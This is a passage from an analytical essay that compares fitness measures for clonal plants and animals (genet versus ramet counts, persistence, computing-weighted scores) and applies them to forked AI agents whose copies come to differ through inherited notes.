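What counts as a shared cause depends partly on the founding event. Withdrawing the weights ends a clone defined by those weights, but a clone defined by its founding memory could survive if the operator moves the notes to another model in time. Keeping memories in a common store adds another shared risk. If there is a 0.02 chance each month that someone corrupts or deletes the store beyond recovery, the clone's monthly chance of ending rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. Duplicated memories would not all be lost at once.

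Plants face a related trade-off. *The effect of ramet mortality on clonal plant growth* contrasts "splitters", whose ramets become fully independent once established, with "integrators", whose ramets stay connected for life. A splitter gives up the help that an integrated clone can send to a ramet in a dry or poor spot. Neither strategy removes every shared risk. Pando's stems stand in one place and have nearly the same genes, so a drought or disease that can kill one may be able to kill many.

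### Bacteria that evolve without sex

The genet count gives the fertilised egg a special place because its combination of genes is new. If this became a general rule, nothing would reproduce unless it made something genetically new. Godfrey-Smith points out that bacteria in a dish divide and compete, yet most of their divisions would then count as growth because they produce cells with the same genes. Viruses would reproduce only when they happened to mutate or recombine, and a pair of identical twins would count as one person.

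The case of the twins conflicts only with common sense, as Janzen's aphid case already does. The bacteria are a more serious problem because they plainly evolve by natural selection, so a rule about reproduction that excludes them can't serve as a foundation for evolutionary theory. Godfrey-Smith holds that reproduction concerns particular things, not kinds of thing, so two exact duplicates are still two, provided we can tell which came from which and roughly where each begins and ends.

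Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, describe a thought experiment that shows the difficulty. A chemostat is a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow while the culture drains out at the same rate. Theirs holds a litre and starts with one *E. coli* cell of a strain that cannot exchange genes. The cell's descendants increase to a billion and stay at that number, because the outflow removes cells as fast as division adds them. If one cell then acquires a mutation that speeds up its division, its descendants will probably take over the vessel, and a later mutation among them can do the same again. By Janzen's method of counting, the vessel has contained one individual throughout, and all the evolution has taken place inside that individual.

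A defender of the genet could say that a mutated cell counts as a new individual. But Pando has been accumulating mutations for thousands of years, and each mutated shoot would presumably found a new genet as well. A better defence is to limit the rule to many-celled organisms. A dividing cell clearly becomes two cells, but when an aspen puts up a shoot, it isn't clear whether anything new has begun, so a fertilised egg is a convenient marker. Godfrey-Smith thinks this explains why botanists find genetic novelty attractive, though he doesn't think it rescues the general principle.

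The limited rule is harder to use for agents. Forking an agent with duplicated memory produces two sessions, each with its own identifier and history, so it is easy to tell that they are separate. This is more like a bacterium dividing than an aspen spreading through its roots. The objection is therefore stronger against treating forks as mere growth than against Janzen's original claim about dandelions. The clone may still be an individual, since something made of reproducing parts can have its own birth and death, as a human body does.

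### Large clones with no offspring

Clarke identifies another problem with counting genets. If a genet reproduces only by founding new genets, a plant that never founds one has zero fitness, however large or old it becomes. Her example is *Hydrilla verticillata*, a water weed that has invaded Florida. Every *Hydrilla* plant there is female, so none can produce seed. The weed spreads instead by tubers and by buds that drop off and drift away. Under the strict genet count its fitness is zero, even though it chokes waterways across the state.

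Aspens come close to this. According to *Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings*, new plants very rarely establish from seed in the Rocky Mountains, and most of the clones there probably began hundreds or thousands of years ago. But seedlings have established from time to time since the last ice age, including large numbers in Yellowstone National Park. A botanist might watch an aspen clone for a whole career, record no offspring, and still be wrong to put its lifetime fitness at zero.

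Clarke's figure of zero doesn't count survival. If fitness includes survival until the next count, as it has so far in this report, a clone that founds no new clones scores one, for itself, at each count while it lives, and zero after that. This is hardly more informative, because a clone that grows from one agent to a million gets the same score as a clone that stays at a single agent.

This could easily be the normal case for agents. Aphids return to sex by themselves at the end of the summer, but nothing in the forking of an agent leads to a new founding event. A clone might multiply for years before anyone uses it to set up an agent with a fresh memory. To account for this, we could either give a clone credit for lasting or growing, or redefine what begins a new clone.

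### Crediting a clone for lasting or growing

Extra ramets can help a genet succeed both by bearing more seeds and by keeping it alive until a good year for seedlings. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard goes further and measures fitness itself by persistence. He came to this idea through clonal plants and colonial animals in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, which he wrote with Alex Rosenberg, defines one lineage as fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a given length of time. Under this definition, leaving offspring is just one effective way of persisting.

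The measure suits clones like those in *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, which mentions that a single coral, seagrass or poplar genet can extend for more than a kilometre. It also needs no new arithmetic, because if a clone founds no new clones, its expected contribution to next year's count of clones is the probability that it will still exist. In the table above, that probability was 0.25 with one copy and 0.89 with twenty.

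One drawback is that which clone counts as fitter depends on the length of time chosen. For example, clone X might face a 1% risk of ending every month, while clone Y faces a 20% risk in its first month and a 0.1% risk in each month after that. X is more likely to last one month (99% against 80%), but Y is more likely to last five years (about 75% against 55%). The order reverses after roughly two years, and Bouchard's definition doesn't specify whether to compare the clones before or after that point.

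Persistence also barely reflects a clone's size. In the table, a clone of three and a clone of twenty have almost the same chance of lasting a year, and a clone of a million would have no better chance than the clone of twenty. A measure based on the biologist Leigh Van Valen's view, described in the same encyclopedia entry, could reflect the difference. He proposed that natural selection is "expected differential expansion", meaning expansion in the resources or energy that a living system controls. A clone of agents might then be fitter if it used more computing power. The entry notes that this measure has trouble with improvements in efficiency. A clone that learned to do the same work with half the computing power would become less fit.

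Measuring expansion in copies avoids that problem, but it gives up much of what Janzen wanted. The clone that went from 20 copies to 27 grew by a factor of 1.35. If forks count as births and deletions as deaths, 1.35 is also the average contribution per copy. Someone who calls 1.35 the clone's fitness can still say there is only one individual, but the number comes from counting copies.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, discuss a deeper limitation of persistence. If some members of a population last longer than others but none reproduces, the mixture changes as the weaker ones disappear. But the population also shrinks with every loss, and is likely to run out before a complex adaptation can build up through many small improvements. Persistence alone can explain why a useful trait has become common, but some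 process like reproduction is needed to explain its origin. Zhang and Li confine their case to biology, so extending it to agents is an analogy, though it seems a fair one. If an operator starts a hundred clones and founds no more, selection between clones can only pick from those hundred.

Neto and Doolittle use their chemostat to answer this objection. Any cell in the vessel can count as the founder of a subclone consisting of itself and all its descendants. At any time there are a billion potential founders, and in the long run the descendants of just one will fill the vessel. A biologist can describe this as some cells reproducing more than others, or as one subclone growing and persisting while the rest die out. Each surviving cell can found a further subclone and mutations keep arising, so the process can repeat and improvements can accumulate. A slow-growing subclone could even outlast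 faster-growing ones if its cells stick to the walls of the chemostat, as some bacteria do, because the outflow doesn't carry them away.

The reply succeeds for the chemostat, but it still depends on reproduction one level down, because cells have to divide and mutate to produce new subclones. Neto and Doolittle accept this, calling reproduction and persistence "two sides of the same explanatory coin". In a population of agents, the corresponding events would be forks followed by changes to the copies' notes. Janzen called that kind of process growth, but on Neto and Doolittle's account it produces whatever variety the clones have.

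Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, tries to explain adaptation without a population. He adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels of letters that opens on one phrase. Opening it by guessing a complete phrase every second would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, opening the lock takes about ten minutes and requires only one lock. Arthur argues that a single entity can adapt cumulatively under three conditions: its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation isn't so great that it destroys earlier gains.

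He applies the conditions to Pando. New stems come up in new places, and they live longer where the soil is good and grazing is light. Each new stem appears within 30 or 40 metres of an older one, a short distance in so large a grove, so a good patch tends to fill up with stems. If shoots could surface anywhere, the good patches would gain no lasting advantage. Pando's shape and density can therefore become better suited to the ground even though Pando has no offspring.

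Arthur keeps growth and reproduction strictly apart, in line with Janzen's view, but he says explicitly that what Pando does is not evolution by natural selection in the usual sense. His theory explains how one clone can improve, but not which of two clones is fitter. The theory is broad enough that Arthur counts the training of a neural network as another example, with the network's parameters as the features that vary. A forked agent's notes fit the theory less well, because a language model writes them in response to what has just happened, so they are far from random.

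### Choosing a different beginning

The other way to avoid zero fitness is to count new clones as starting more often. Some biologists hold that a new individual starts wherever the life cycle narrows to a single cell, with or without fertilisation. Clarke explains that, on this view, strawberry runners and aspen shoots are still growth because they start from many cells. Dandelion seeds formed without fertilisation and aphids born without mating count as new individuals because each starts from one cell, so a dandelion that never reproduces sexually can still have thousands of offspring.

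The single-cell rule undermines Janzen's argument, because it counts the copies in his two main examples as separate individuals. *Hydrilla*'s tubers and buds still don't count as offspring under the rule, because they are many-celled. Biologists who favour the rule also disagree about how to apply it. Richard Dawkins, one of its best-known defenders, thinks that where runners pass on many mutations, the proper unit is the individual cell, not everything that grew from the seed.

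An agent has no cells, but its memory can narrow in a comparable way. When Zhao and Zhao's software made Adam from Lucy, it passed on Lucy's code, prompts and skills but not its memories. If such a fresh start counts as the beginning of a new clone, clones can reproduce and their fitness can rise above one. But that fitness then depends heavily on how operators usually set up their agents. Suppose two operators each need fifty more agents. The first forks an existing agent fifty times with its memory intact, and the second sets up fifty new agents from the same code without any memories. The first operator's clone has grown by fifty copies but has no offspring, while the second's has fifty offspring, although both companies may have fifty more agents doing the same job equally well.

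## The argument for counting each copy

If we count each copy, both operators have gained fifty agents, whether the new agents start with the old notes or with none. Every fork counts as a birth, and a clone is a family of agents rather than a single agent with many parts.

### Ramets as parents

When a stem comes up from aspen roots, some botanists count it as a new individual and the older stem as its parent. Clarke lists the ecologists Torbjörn Fagerström, Juha Tuomi and Timo Vuorisalo among the defenders of this view.

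One argument for counting each copy is that a ramet has a life cycle. An aspen stem sprouts, grows, flowers, ages and dies. Pando, an aspen clone, does all of these at once in different places, so it makes little sense to ask whether Pando is young or mature.

Fagerström argues that a new part of a plant counts as offspring if it is *totipotent*, meaning able to give rise to every part of an adult plant, including the flowers, regardless of its size or origin. Ramets are totipotent, just as seedlings are. Each ramet therefore has two kinds of offspring, seeds and daughter ramets, and its fitness is the sum of the two. Botanists usually weight the sum by relatedness, because a seedling gets only about half its genes from each parent. If each daughter ramet counts as one and each seedling as a half, a ramet that produces two of each has a fitness of 3.

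A similar weighting could distinguish the two operators after all. Fifty agents forked with the original's memories inherit more from it than fifty that receive only its code, so although both groups would count as offspring, the first would count for more. Sexual reproduction sets the discount at roughly a half for plants, but nothing in software fixes its size.

The totipotency test also explains why a cow doesn't reproduce by gaining cells, since a muscle cell can't grow into a calf. The test works less well within a plant. Clarke notes that most cells from a tree can, with careful treatment, grow into a whole new tree, so the test risks counting every oak as many individuals. Tuomi and Vuorisalo partly accept this consequence, saying that only *modules*, repeated building blocks such as a shoot with its own growing tip, truly reproduce.

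Aarssen (2014), in *Estimating fitness from offspring counts in clonal seed plants*, stops at a larger unit, the "rooted unit", which is root and shoot tissue that meet at a local junction in the plant's vessels. An oak is one rooted unit however many branches it has, while a strawberry plant that has rooted from a runner is a separate unit from its parent. The stopping point is clearer for software than for either plant, because an operator can run or fork one copy without the others but can't run a single message from that copy's history.

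Aarssen also answers the objection that a ramet still connected to its parent is only a part. A young ramet may draw food from its parent, but so does an embryo in a seed. Mature ramets may help each other for life, but neighbouring plants of species that never clone also help each other. If the same reasoning holds for agents, copies that read from a common store can still count separately. This argument by analogy leaves open whether such copies differ enough for selection to act on them.

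The ramet count gives a sensible answer for *Hydrilla*, the all-female water weed whose fitness is zero on a strict genet count. Each tuber or drifting bud that grows into a plant counts as an offspring, so a botanist can compare *Hydrilla* plants by how many offspring they leave. The weed's spread through Florida then counts as high fitness.

Critics reply that such plants do well only in the short run. Without sex they can't make new combinations of genes, so a sudden change in conditions could wipe them out. According to Clarke, each side can cite comparisons of sexual and asexual groups in its favour. The critics also predict that harmful mutations will build up in clonal plants, but researchers who looked for this have not found unusually high levels. Clonal plants may mutate less than expected, or selection among their parts may be removing the harmful mutations. Even if the critics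 are right about the long run, that is only a reason to expect *Hydrilla* to leave fewer descendants later, and a plant that is choking a canal has already left some.

### Passing on structure without material

Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion by asking how little Darwinian change requires. Suppose a strawberry puts out runners, and the new plants differ in how many runners they produce and pass these differences on to the plants that grow from their runners. The more productive kind will then become more common. Godfrey-Smith argues that even if this doesn't count as reproduction because a runner connects the plants, "reproduction-like processes are enough" for Darwinian change.

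*A general model for selection among modules in haplo-diploid life histories* (2001) draws the same conclusion from the biology of plants and other organisms made of repeated parts. The parts of a clone can differ in ways that their descendants inherit, so a theory of selection can't be limited to individuals that began as fertilised eggs.

The philosopher James Griesemer has proposed that offspring in biology must be made from parts of their parents. A strawberry runner is made of its parent's tissue, but a forked agent gets no material from the original, so it might seem not to count as offspring.

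Godfrey-Smith rejects the requirement that parents pass material to their offspring because of retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, it inserts a DNA copy of those genes into the cell's DNA. The cell later copies them back into RNA and builds the proteins for a new viral coat. The new virus closely resembles the old one because the old one determined its structure, but the cell supplied the material. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal reproduction*. Retroviruses evolve, and small differences between them pass reliably to the next generation, so evolution can't depend on a transfer of material.

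Forking fits this description well. The original determines what the new copy remembers, and the computer provides the storage and processing, much as the cell provides the virus with raw materials and machinery. Retroviruses are biological evidence that evolution can occur even when parents pass no material to their offspring. Whether a particular group of agents is evolving also depends on whether the copies differ and pass on their differences.

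Another of Godfrey-Smith's examples is the prion, a misfolded protein that causes normal proteins of the same kind to misfold in the same way. The "offspring" already existed as a protein and has only taken on the shape of its "parent". Godfrey-Smith thinks it very dubious to call this reproduction.

An operator can do something similar to agents. Suppose the operator overwrites the poor notes of ten running agents with the notes of an eleventh, better agent. Nobody has forked an agent and there are still eleven copies, so a simple count would record no births, even though the better notes now guide eleven agents instead of one. For anyone studying how notes spread, it makes more sense to record ten deaths and ten births, because each of the ten sessions now continues from a different memory.

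### Calculating fitness per copy

If copies are the units, the fitness of a copy is

w = s + f

where *s* is its chance of surviving the next period and *f* is the expected number of new copies forked from it in that period. A surviving copy counts once, for itself, and each new fork adds another.

Harper's equation for the size of a genet gives the same result if we divide it by the number of parts at the start, so both sides of the botanical dispute can use the same field notes. In the clone that grew from 20 copies to 27, 15 of the 20 survived, so *s* was 0.75, and the operator forked 12 more, so *f* was 0.6. These add up to the growth factor of 1.35.

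Two hypothetical agents each begin as a single copy. People often fork the first but also delete its copies fairly often, so *s* is 0.9 a month and *f* is 0.3. People seldom fork the second but never delete its copies, so *s* is 1.0 and *f* is 0.1. If these rates stay constant, the expected number of copies of each agent after ten months is *w* to the tenth power.

| | Often forked, sometimes deleted | Seldom forked, never deleted |
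|---|---|---|
| Survival per month (s) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| New forks per month (f) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fitness per copy (w) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Expected copies after ten months | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Chance that any copy remains | 76% | 100% |
| Clones, if any copy remains | 1 | 1 |

Counting clones can't distinguish the two agents if both survive. Counting copies shows that the first agent's notes are likely to become much more common, which matters to anyone predicting what most agents will be like next year.

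Ranking the agents by their chance of survival reverses the order. If people fork a copy at most once a month, and forking and deletion happen independently, the first agent has about a 24% chance of losing every copy within ten months, mostly because someone deletes its few early copies. A follower of Bouchard, who measures fitness by persistence, would call the second agent fitter. Persistence is the right measure for an operator who needs to keep one working version of some notes, but it is a poor guide to which notes will fill the population.

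An average also hides the separate contributions of *s* and *f*. A copy with *s* = 0.2 and *f* = 1.0 has the same fitness as one with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, but hardly any copies of the first kind would last long enough to learn much. Anyone who cares about accumulated experience needs both values.

### What researchers on AI evolution count

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) comes closest to counting copies. It defines fitness as the mean number of viable offspring, meaning offspring that can themselves reproduce, and tests it on very small language models.

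These models reproduce by writing out a text that serves as their genome, not by copying their weights. A model writes the text when given the prompt "Let there be life!" The text is a program that trains a new model on the text itself, so the new model can then write it out too. Random errors in the writing become mutations. A sealed software environment runs the programs and prevents a new model from copying its parent's file.

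Hintze deliberately began with a poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, so selection had room to improve it. The population had 100 places, and each model could use 40 trillion computing operations. Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion of them, and each offspring took another trillion, so the ancestor could produce 24. The environment then pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce. By the end of 16 generations, the models were copying themselves exactly 92% of the time, and the average number of exact copies per place had risen from about 1 to 20. Two mutations that changed how the models trained accounted for the improvement, and all 88 viable models in the last generation had inherited both.

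No parent survives into the next generation in this design, so *s* is zero and fitness depends entirely on offspring. If the ancestor's creation is the founding event, the experiment contained one clone throughout, and a count of clones would miss the spread of both mutations. The experiment is evidence that counting individual descendants can reveal evolution within a clone of AI systems, although the models were tiny and Hintze chose the rules they competed under.

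Hintze also shows why a large number of births isn't enough for evolution by selection. Exact copies of a weight file can multiply, but they have no differences for selection to act on. In another experiment, models passed on their weights and wrote the program that copied and mutated them. Twelve populations stopped changing after nearly all their viable members were writing a version that had lost the mutation step, though they kept producing identical offspring. Forked agents usually share unchanged weights too, so any heritable differences between them would have to come from something else, such as their notes.

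In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses a much larger unit. The organism is a whole trained model with fixed weights, and the population is the set of existing models and variants. A model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train another model to imitate it, or use it as the basis for the next generation. Changes to a single model during training count as its development, like an animal's growth before it breeds.

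A million running copies of one model therefore count no more than ten copies would. This is close to treating all copies with the same weights as one clone, and it is just as coarse for comparing agents by their notes. But it suits Dalla Riva's question of whether competition between models favours those that track real differences in the world.

Dalla Riva tested the idea on populations of small models. In one experiment, the inherited trait was the share of training text in which computer code kept its brackets. Models scored well if they predicted properly bracketed code better than code with shuffled brackets. Over 25 generations of selection, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Dalla Riva cautions that the paper's assumptions are more plausible for these laboratory populations than for the commercial AI market, where tests change and engineers may alter the goal.

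Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, count individuals but judge a *lineage*, meaning a group that inherits the same behaviour, by how fast its numbers grow. Their model is theoretical. Each individual chooses one of two actions. Conditions then favour one action for everybody, so those who chose it leave *m* offspring each and the others leave none. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *x* of the lineage chooses it, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

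log m + p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x)

This is greatest when *x* equals *p*, so a lineage does best in the long run if its members split between the actions in proportion to each action's chance of success.

The logarithm matters because the average number of copies can mislead when the same chance event affects every copy. Take *m* = 2 and *p* = 0.6, and suppose every copy chooses the first action. The expected number of copies grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so one copy becomes an average of about 6.2 after ten generations, matching the often-forked agent in the table. But here the lineage has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 copies and a 99.4% chance of having none. If 60% of a large lineage chooses the first action and 40% the second, the expected growth factor is only 1.04, but the lineage can't die out in one bad generation and typically grows by about 2% per generation.

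The formula w = s + f is therefore most reliable when copies succeed or fail independently. When one event can delete them all, an analyst should also calculate the growth of the whole clone across good and bad periods. That calculation is still based on the number of copies, so it doesn't require treating the clone as one individual.

Lo and Zhao's simulations give another reason not to infer too much from head counts. In them, conditions changed so that a different behaviour became best, and only one individual in 10,000 already had it. With natural selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of its lost growth, as the rare lineage slowly replaced the common one. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took about 22 generations. When they could also try out a variant of their behaviour in each generation before learning, it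 took about 6.2. In the two faster cases, the population adapted mostly because the common lineage improved, so neither lineage had to replace the other. If agents behave similarly, a group may get much better at its work even though every copy has the same fitness.

### Copies that exist but do not run

So far each copy has counted as one. That is reasonable for strawberry plants, because each plant has to gather light and water to stay alive. But a copy of an agent may be a saved history that nobody has opened for months. If each history takes a megabyte, a script can fork an agent 10,000 times in a month and fill only ten gigabytes of disk. The agent's fitness for that month would be about 10,001, even if none of the new copies had done anything.

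Storage also makes survival hard to define. If an archived copy counts as alive, *s* stays close to 1 for as long as people keep their files, and hardly any agent has a fitness below 1. If it counts as dead, an operator can revive it by opening it. A log of forks doesn't solve the problem if, like L3M's, it also lists retired agents.

Botanists face a similar difficulty with seeds. Clarke notes that vast numbers of them lie buried out of sight. A seed may rot or germinate, so counting buried seeds is a poor way to predict how many plants will grow.

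Counting only active copies, meaning those that did some work during the period, would exclude the 10,000 unopened forks. But it would also exclude an archived master copy from which an operator sets up every new agent. The master may never run, so it could score zero even though it is the parent of all the others.

Another remedy is to measure computing time. Gardner and Mangel (1999), in *Modeling Investments in Seeds, Clonal Offspring, and Translocation in a Clonal Plant*, show how botanists can combine number with size. Their model follows a plant through one season. In each period it can grow, make seeds, start a new ramet or send food to an existing one. At the end of the season, a parent ramet of mass B₁ and a daughter of mass B₂ contribute

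B₁^z + B₂^z

to the genet's fitness. When *z* is close to 0, each living ramet counts as about one, whatever its size. When *z* is 1, only their total mass matters, and above 1 large ramets count for more than their share. The choice affects what the plant should do. In the model, feeding an established daughter becomes more worthwhile when size counts for more than number.

The same formula works with computing hours in place of mass. Suppose one clone has ten copies that each run for an hour a day, and another has two copies that each run for eight hours. With *z* close to 0, the scores are about 10 and 2. With *z* = 1, they are 10 and 16, so the second clone scores higher. An unopened fork adds nothing in either case because it has not run.

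However, measuring fitness by computing time has the same problem with efficiency as Van Valen's measure of expansion. One of Hintze's experiments followed a single line of models under selection for copying accurately and with little computation. The computation needed for each copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 0.0026 trillion, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. A measure based on computing time would have recorded this improvement as a steep drop in fitness. It would also overrate an agent stuck in a loop, which can run all month and produce nothing.

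Hintze's requirement that offspring be viable suggests a better rule: count only offspring that go on to reproduce. In an earlier version of the population experiment, models that used fewer resources to replicate were more likely to become parents. One mutant, which hardly trained its offspring, was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Under the better rule, the mutant's fitness would have been zero.

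The corresponding rule for agents is to count a copy only if it does more work or someone forks it during the next period. The table applies each rule to an invented company.

| | Copies that exist | Copies that ran this month | Computing hours this month | Copies used next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forks that nobody opens | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies in regular use | 20 | 20 | 700 | 20 |
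| Archived master copy, forked next month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy stuck in a loop, then deleted | 1 | 1 | 700 | 0 |

Only the last column excludes the unopened forks and the stuck copy but includes the master. The rule can still be manipulated, because a script could briefly activate each of the 10,000 forks. Requiring a minimum amount of work would make that more expensive. The rule also delays the result by a month, and it would miss a master copy that the operator uses only once a year. A longer wait would catch the master, but by then the operator may have replaced most of the agents the rule was meant to count.

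## How copies of one clone come to differ

The case for treating a clone as one individual is strongest when its parts are alike, because it then matters little which of them survive. Mutation gradually makes the parts of a plant or aphid clone differ, whereas lasting differences among forked agents come mainly from their memories.

### Mutation during growth

A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and it makes a few mistakes each time. Godfrey-Smith works out roughly how many for a human cell. Each of its 6 billion or so DNA letters has about a 3-in-10-billion chance of changing at a division, which gives

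(6 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^-10) = 1.8

changed letters per division. If two cells in one person descend from a cell that lived 40 divisions ago, 80 divisions separate them, and they should differ at about 144 letters. Most of these lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of mutation, some of them more frequent, so hardly any two cells in a body have exactly the same DNA.

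A genet whose parts have come to differ in this way is a *mosaic*. People are mosaics too, but they rarely pass the differences on. Human eggs and sperm come from a line of cells that separates from the rest of the body early in life, so children don't inherit a mutation in a parent's skin or liver.

Plants don't set their sex cells apart early in development. A shoot grows from its tip, where a small group of cells keeps dividing, and the descendants of those cells form leaves, side branches and eventually flowers. A mutation in the tip can therefore reach the seeds. Two branches of an oak that parted centuries ago make their pollen from separate lines of cells, each with its own mutations. Some animals are similar. Yu (2022) notes in *Multi-level genetic variation and somatic genetic drift in the model seagrass species* that sponges and flatworms may set their sex cells apart late in development,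 and that corals can pass mutations from the rest of the body into their eggs or sperm.

These mutations can add up in a tall, old tree. Hanlon, Otto and Aitken (2019), in *Somatic mutations substantially increase the per‐generation mutation rate in the conifer*, compared DNA from the tops and bottoms of 20 Sitka spruces that averaged 76 metres tall. They estimated that about 2.7 in every 100 million DNA letters change in one generation, which is among the highest per-generation rates for any plant, animal or fungus.

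Whether a mutation counts as heritable can depend on what counts as an offspring. Pinot meunier, a traditional champagne grape, is a close relative of Pinot noir, but it is smaller, has different leaves and ripens earlier. Godfrey-Smith explains that the growing tip of a vine has three layers of cells, and that the mutation behind these differences is in the first layer. Pollen and ovules come from the second, so the vine's seeds do not inherit the mutation. A cutting includes all three layers, and growers have multiplied Pinot meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years. As a result, a first-layer cell in a French vine is more closely related to first-layer cells in New Zealand vines than to the second-layer cell beside it. The vine's distinctive traits are therefore heritable if ramets count as offspring, but not if only seedlings do.

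### Differences within seagrass, aspen and aphid clones

Sequencing lets researchers count the differences between ramets. Eelgrass is a flowering plant that forms underwater meadows, and its shoots become physically independent after about two years. Yu describes a study of 24 shoots from one meadow in southwest Finland. All 24 shared 31,777 genetic variants in a form that sexual reproduction would have broken up, so they belonged to one genet. At another 7,054 places in the genome, the shoots differed from one another throughout their tissue. On average, two shoots differed at 1,216 of these places, and 432 of the 7,054 differences altered a protein.

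*A somatic genetic clock for clonal species* explains how a mutation in one cell can spread through a whole shoot. An eelgrass shoot grows from roughly 7 to 12 stem cells, and three or four of them give rise to each new shoot. Suppose a mutation arises in one of ten stem cells. A new shoot that starts from three of the ten has a 30% chance of including the mutated cell. If it does, about a third of the new shoot's stem cells will have the mutation, and the shoot after that might start from three mutated cells or from none. After enough branchings, the mutation is either in every stem cell or gone. If it doesn't affect growth, it has a one-in-ten chance of spreading to all of them.

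Mutations spread throughout shoots at a steady enough rate to serve as a clock. Researchers calibrated the clock on cultivated eelgrass that was 4 and 17 years old, then used it to date 15 wild genets. The oldest, in Finland, had been growing for about 1,400 years.

Many of these differences probably have no effect, and a genome sequence can't show whether one shoot grows better than another. But some do seem to matter. Yu, Boström and colleagues (2020), in *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass*, found evidence that selection acts against harmful mutations, more strongly among the cells within a shoot than among shoots.

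The evidence from aspen is less precise. Ally and colleagues estimated the ages of aspen clones from mutations at 14 markers in 719 stems from 20 clones. They counted a mutation only if two repeat tests of the same stem confirmed it. For Pando, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth’s largest organisms, Pando* reports on more than 500 samples from the grove and its neighbours. Samples taken close together shared more mutations than samples taken far apart, especially in leaves, but the pattern was weak across the whole grove. The researchers estimated that Pando is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old.

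In its assessment, the journal eLife called the evidence for several of these conclusions incomplete. The researchers had read only part of the genome, and too few times to identify rare mutations reliably. They acknowledge that they may have missed about 80% of the real mutations, or that only 20% of those they found may be real. According to one published review, the weak link between distance and genetic difference suggests many false positives. The age estimate also depends on a mutation rate from another tree species. Pando is almost certainly a mosaic, since aspens and other old plants are, but we can't tell from this study how much its stems differ.

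Aphids multiply much faster than aspens, so their clones have more chances to mutate. Loxdale (2008), in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a ‘super-organism’*, cites an estimate that 170 billion spotted alfalfa aphids arose in one Californian valley over two growing seasons, probably from one or a few founders. If one aphid in 10 million has a new mutation in a given gene, that gene would mutate about 17,000 times.

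Loxdale's most direct evidence comes from a laboratory study of phylloxera, an aphid-like insect. Researchers followed eight asexual lineages for 15 generations and tested 156 insects. Of these, 123 (79%) had at least one changed genetic marker, and changes appeared from the first generation onward.

Loxdale goes further than the evidence in concluding that asexual aphid lineages "cannot be considered as ‘evolutionary individuals’ in any sense of the term". The phylloxera study shows that members of a clone differ genetically, but a clone defined by descent doesn't have to be uniform. An ordinary tree isn't uniform either. *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis* reports mutations in 28 leaf samples from across the canopy of one 149-year-old orange tree, yet few people would deny that it is one tree. Some of Loxdale's other examples, such as aphids that prefer different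 host plants, concern differences between clones, which Janzen's view allows. The markers do show, however, that evolution can happen within an aphid clone.

How people propagate a clone also affects how quickly it changes. *Genome degradation in plant tissue culture* compares walnut clones and reports more mutations in embryos multiplied in laboratory culture than in shoots or trees. How much an agent's copies differ likewise depends on what the copying method preserves.

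Aphids can inherit differences without a change in their genes. Some peach-potato aphids resist insecticides by making large amounts of a protective enzyme. Loxdale describes lineages that made less of it over several generations after spraying stopped, although they kept the same number of copies of the enzyme's gene. Chemical marks on the DNA control whether the gene is active. This resembles forked agents more closely than mutation does, because the underlying code stays the same while something attached to it changes.

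### From one fork to the next generation

A computer can copy a file of weights without error, so agents have no equivalent of the 1.8 mutations per division. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building populations from one small model, attributes the differences between agents with identical weights to random word choice, different tasks and messages, and different memories. If the randomness is turned off and all the agents receive the same inputs, the whole population behaves like a single agent.

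Only differences in memory are likely to last. Random choices vary from one run to the next, and a difference caused by the task ends when the task changes, unless the agent writes something down.

In an invented example, an operator forks a programming agent on Monday into two copies, A and B, with the same weights and the same twelve notes. A works on payments. On Tuesday it finds that the program charged a customer twice although every test had passed, so it adds a note to check results by hand. B works on the search page, where the full set of tests takes 40 minutes, so it adds a note to run only the tests for the files it has changed.

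The following week the operator starts a fresh session with each copy and asks both to fix the way the program displays dates. A runs all the tests and then checks the page itself, while B runs three tests and finishes much sooner. The weights and the task are the same, so apart from chance, the difference comes from the notes.

The operator now forks each copy twice. A1 and A2 check results by hand, even though neither has worked on payments. B1 and B2 run only a few tests. The clone now contains two lineages with different habits, though nobody has changed the weights. If the operator moves A1 to the search page, A1 may add B's shortcut to its inherited notes, or decide that the old note no longer applies and delete it.

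Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, calls agents of this kind "Lamarckian machines", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. A blacksmith's children don't inherit a blacksmith's muscles, but a new agent can start with everything an earlier one recorded. Menon expects useful lessons to accumulate as each generation starts where the last one ended. This argument is based on how the software works, and it applies to mistakes as well. If A's note rested on a misunderstanding, A1 and A2 would inherit it.

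### Dividing a memory among descendants

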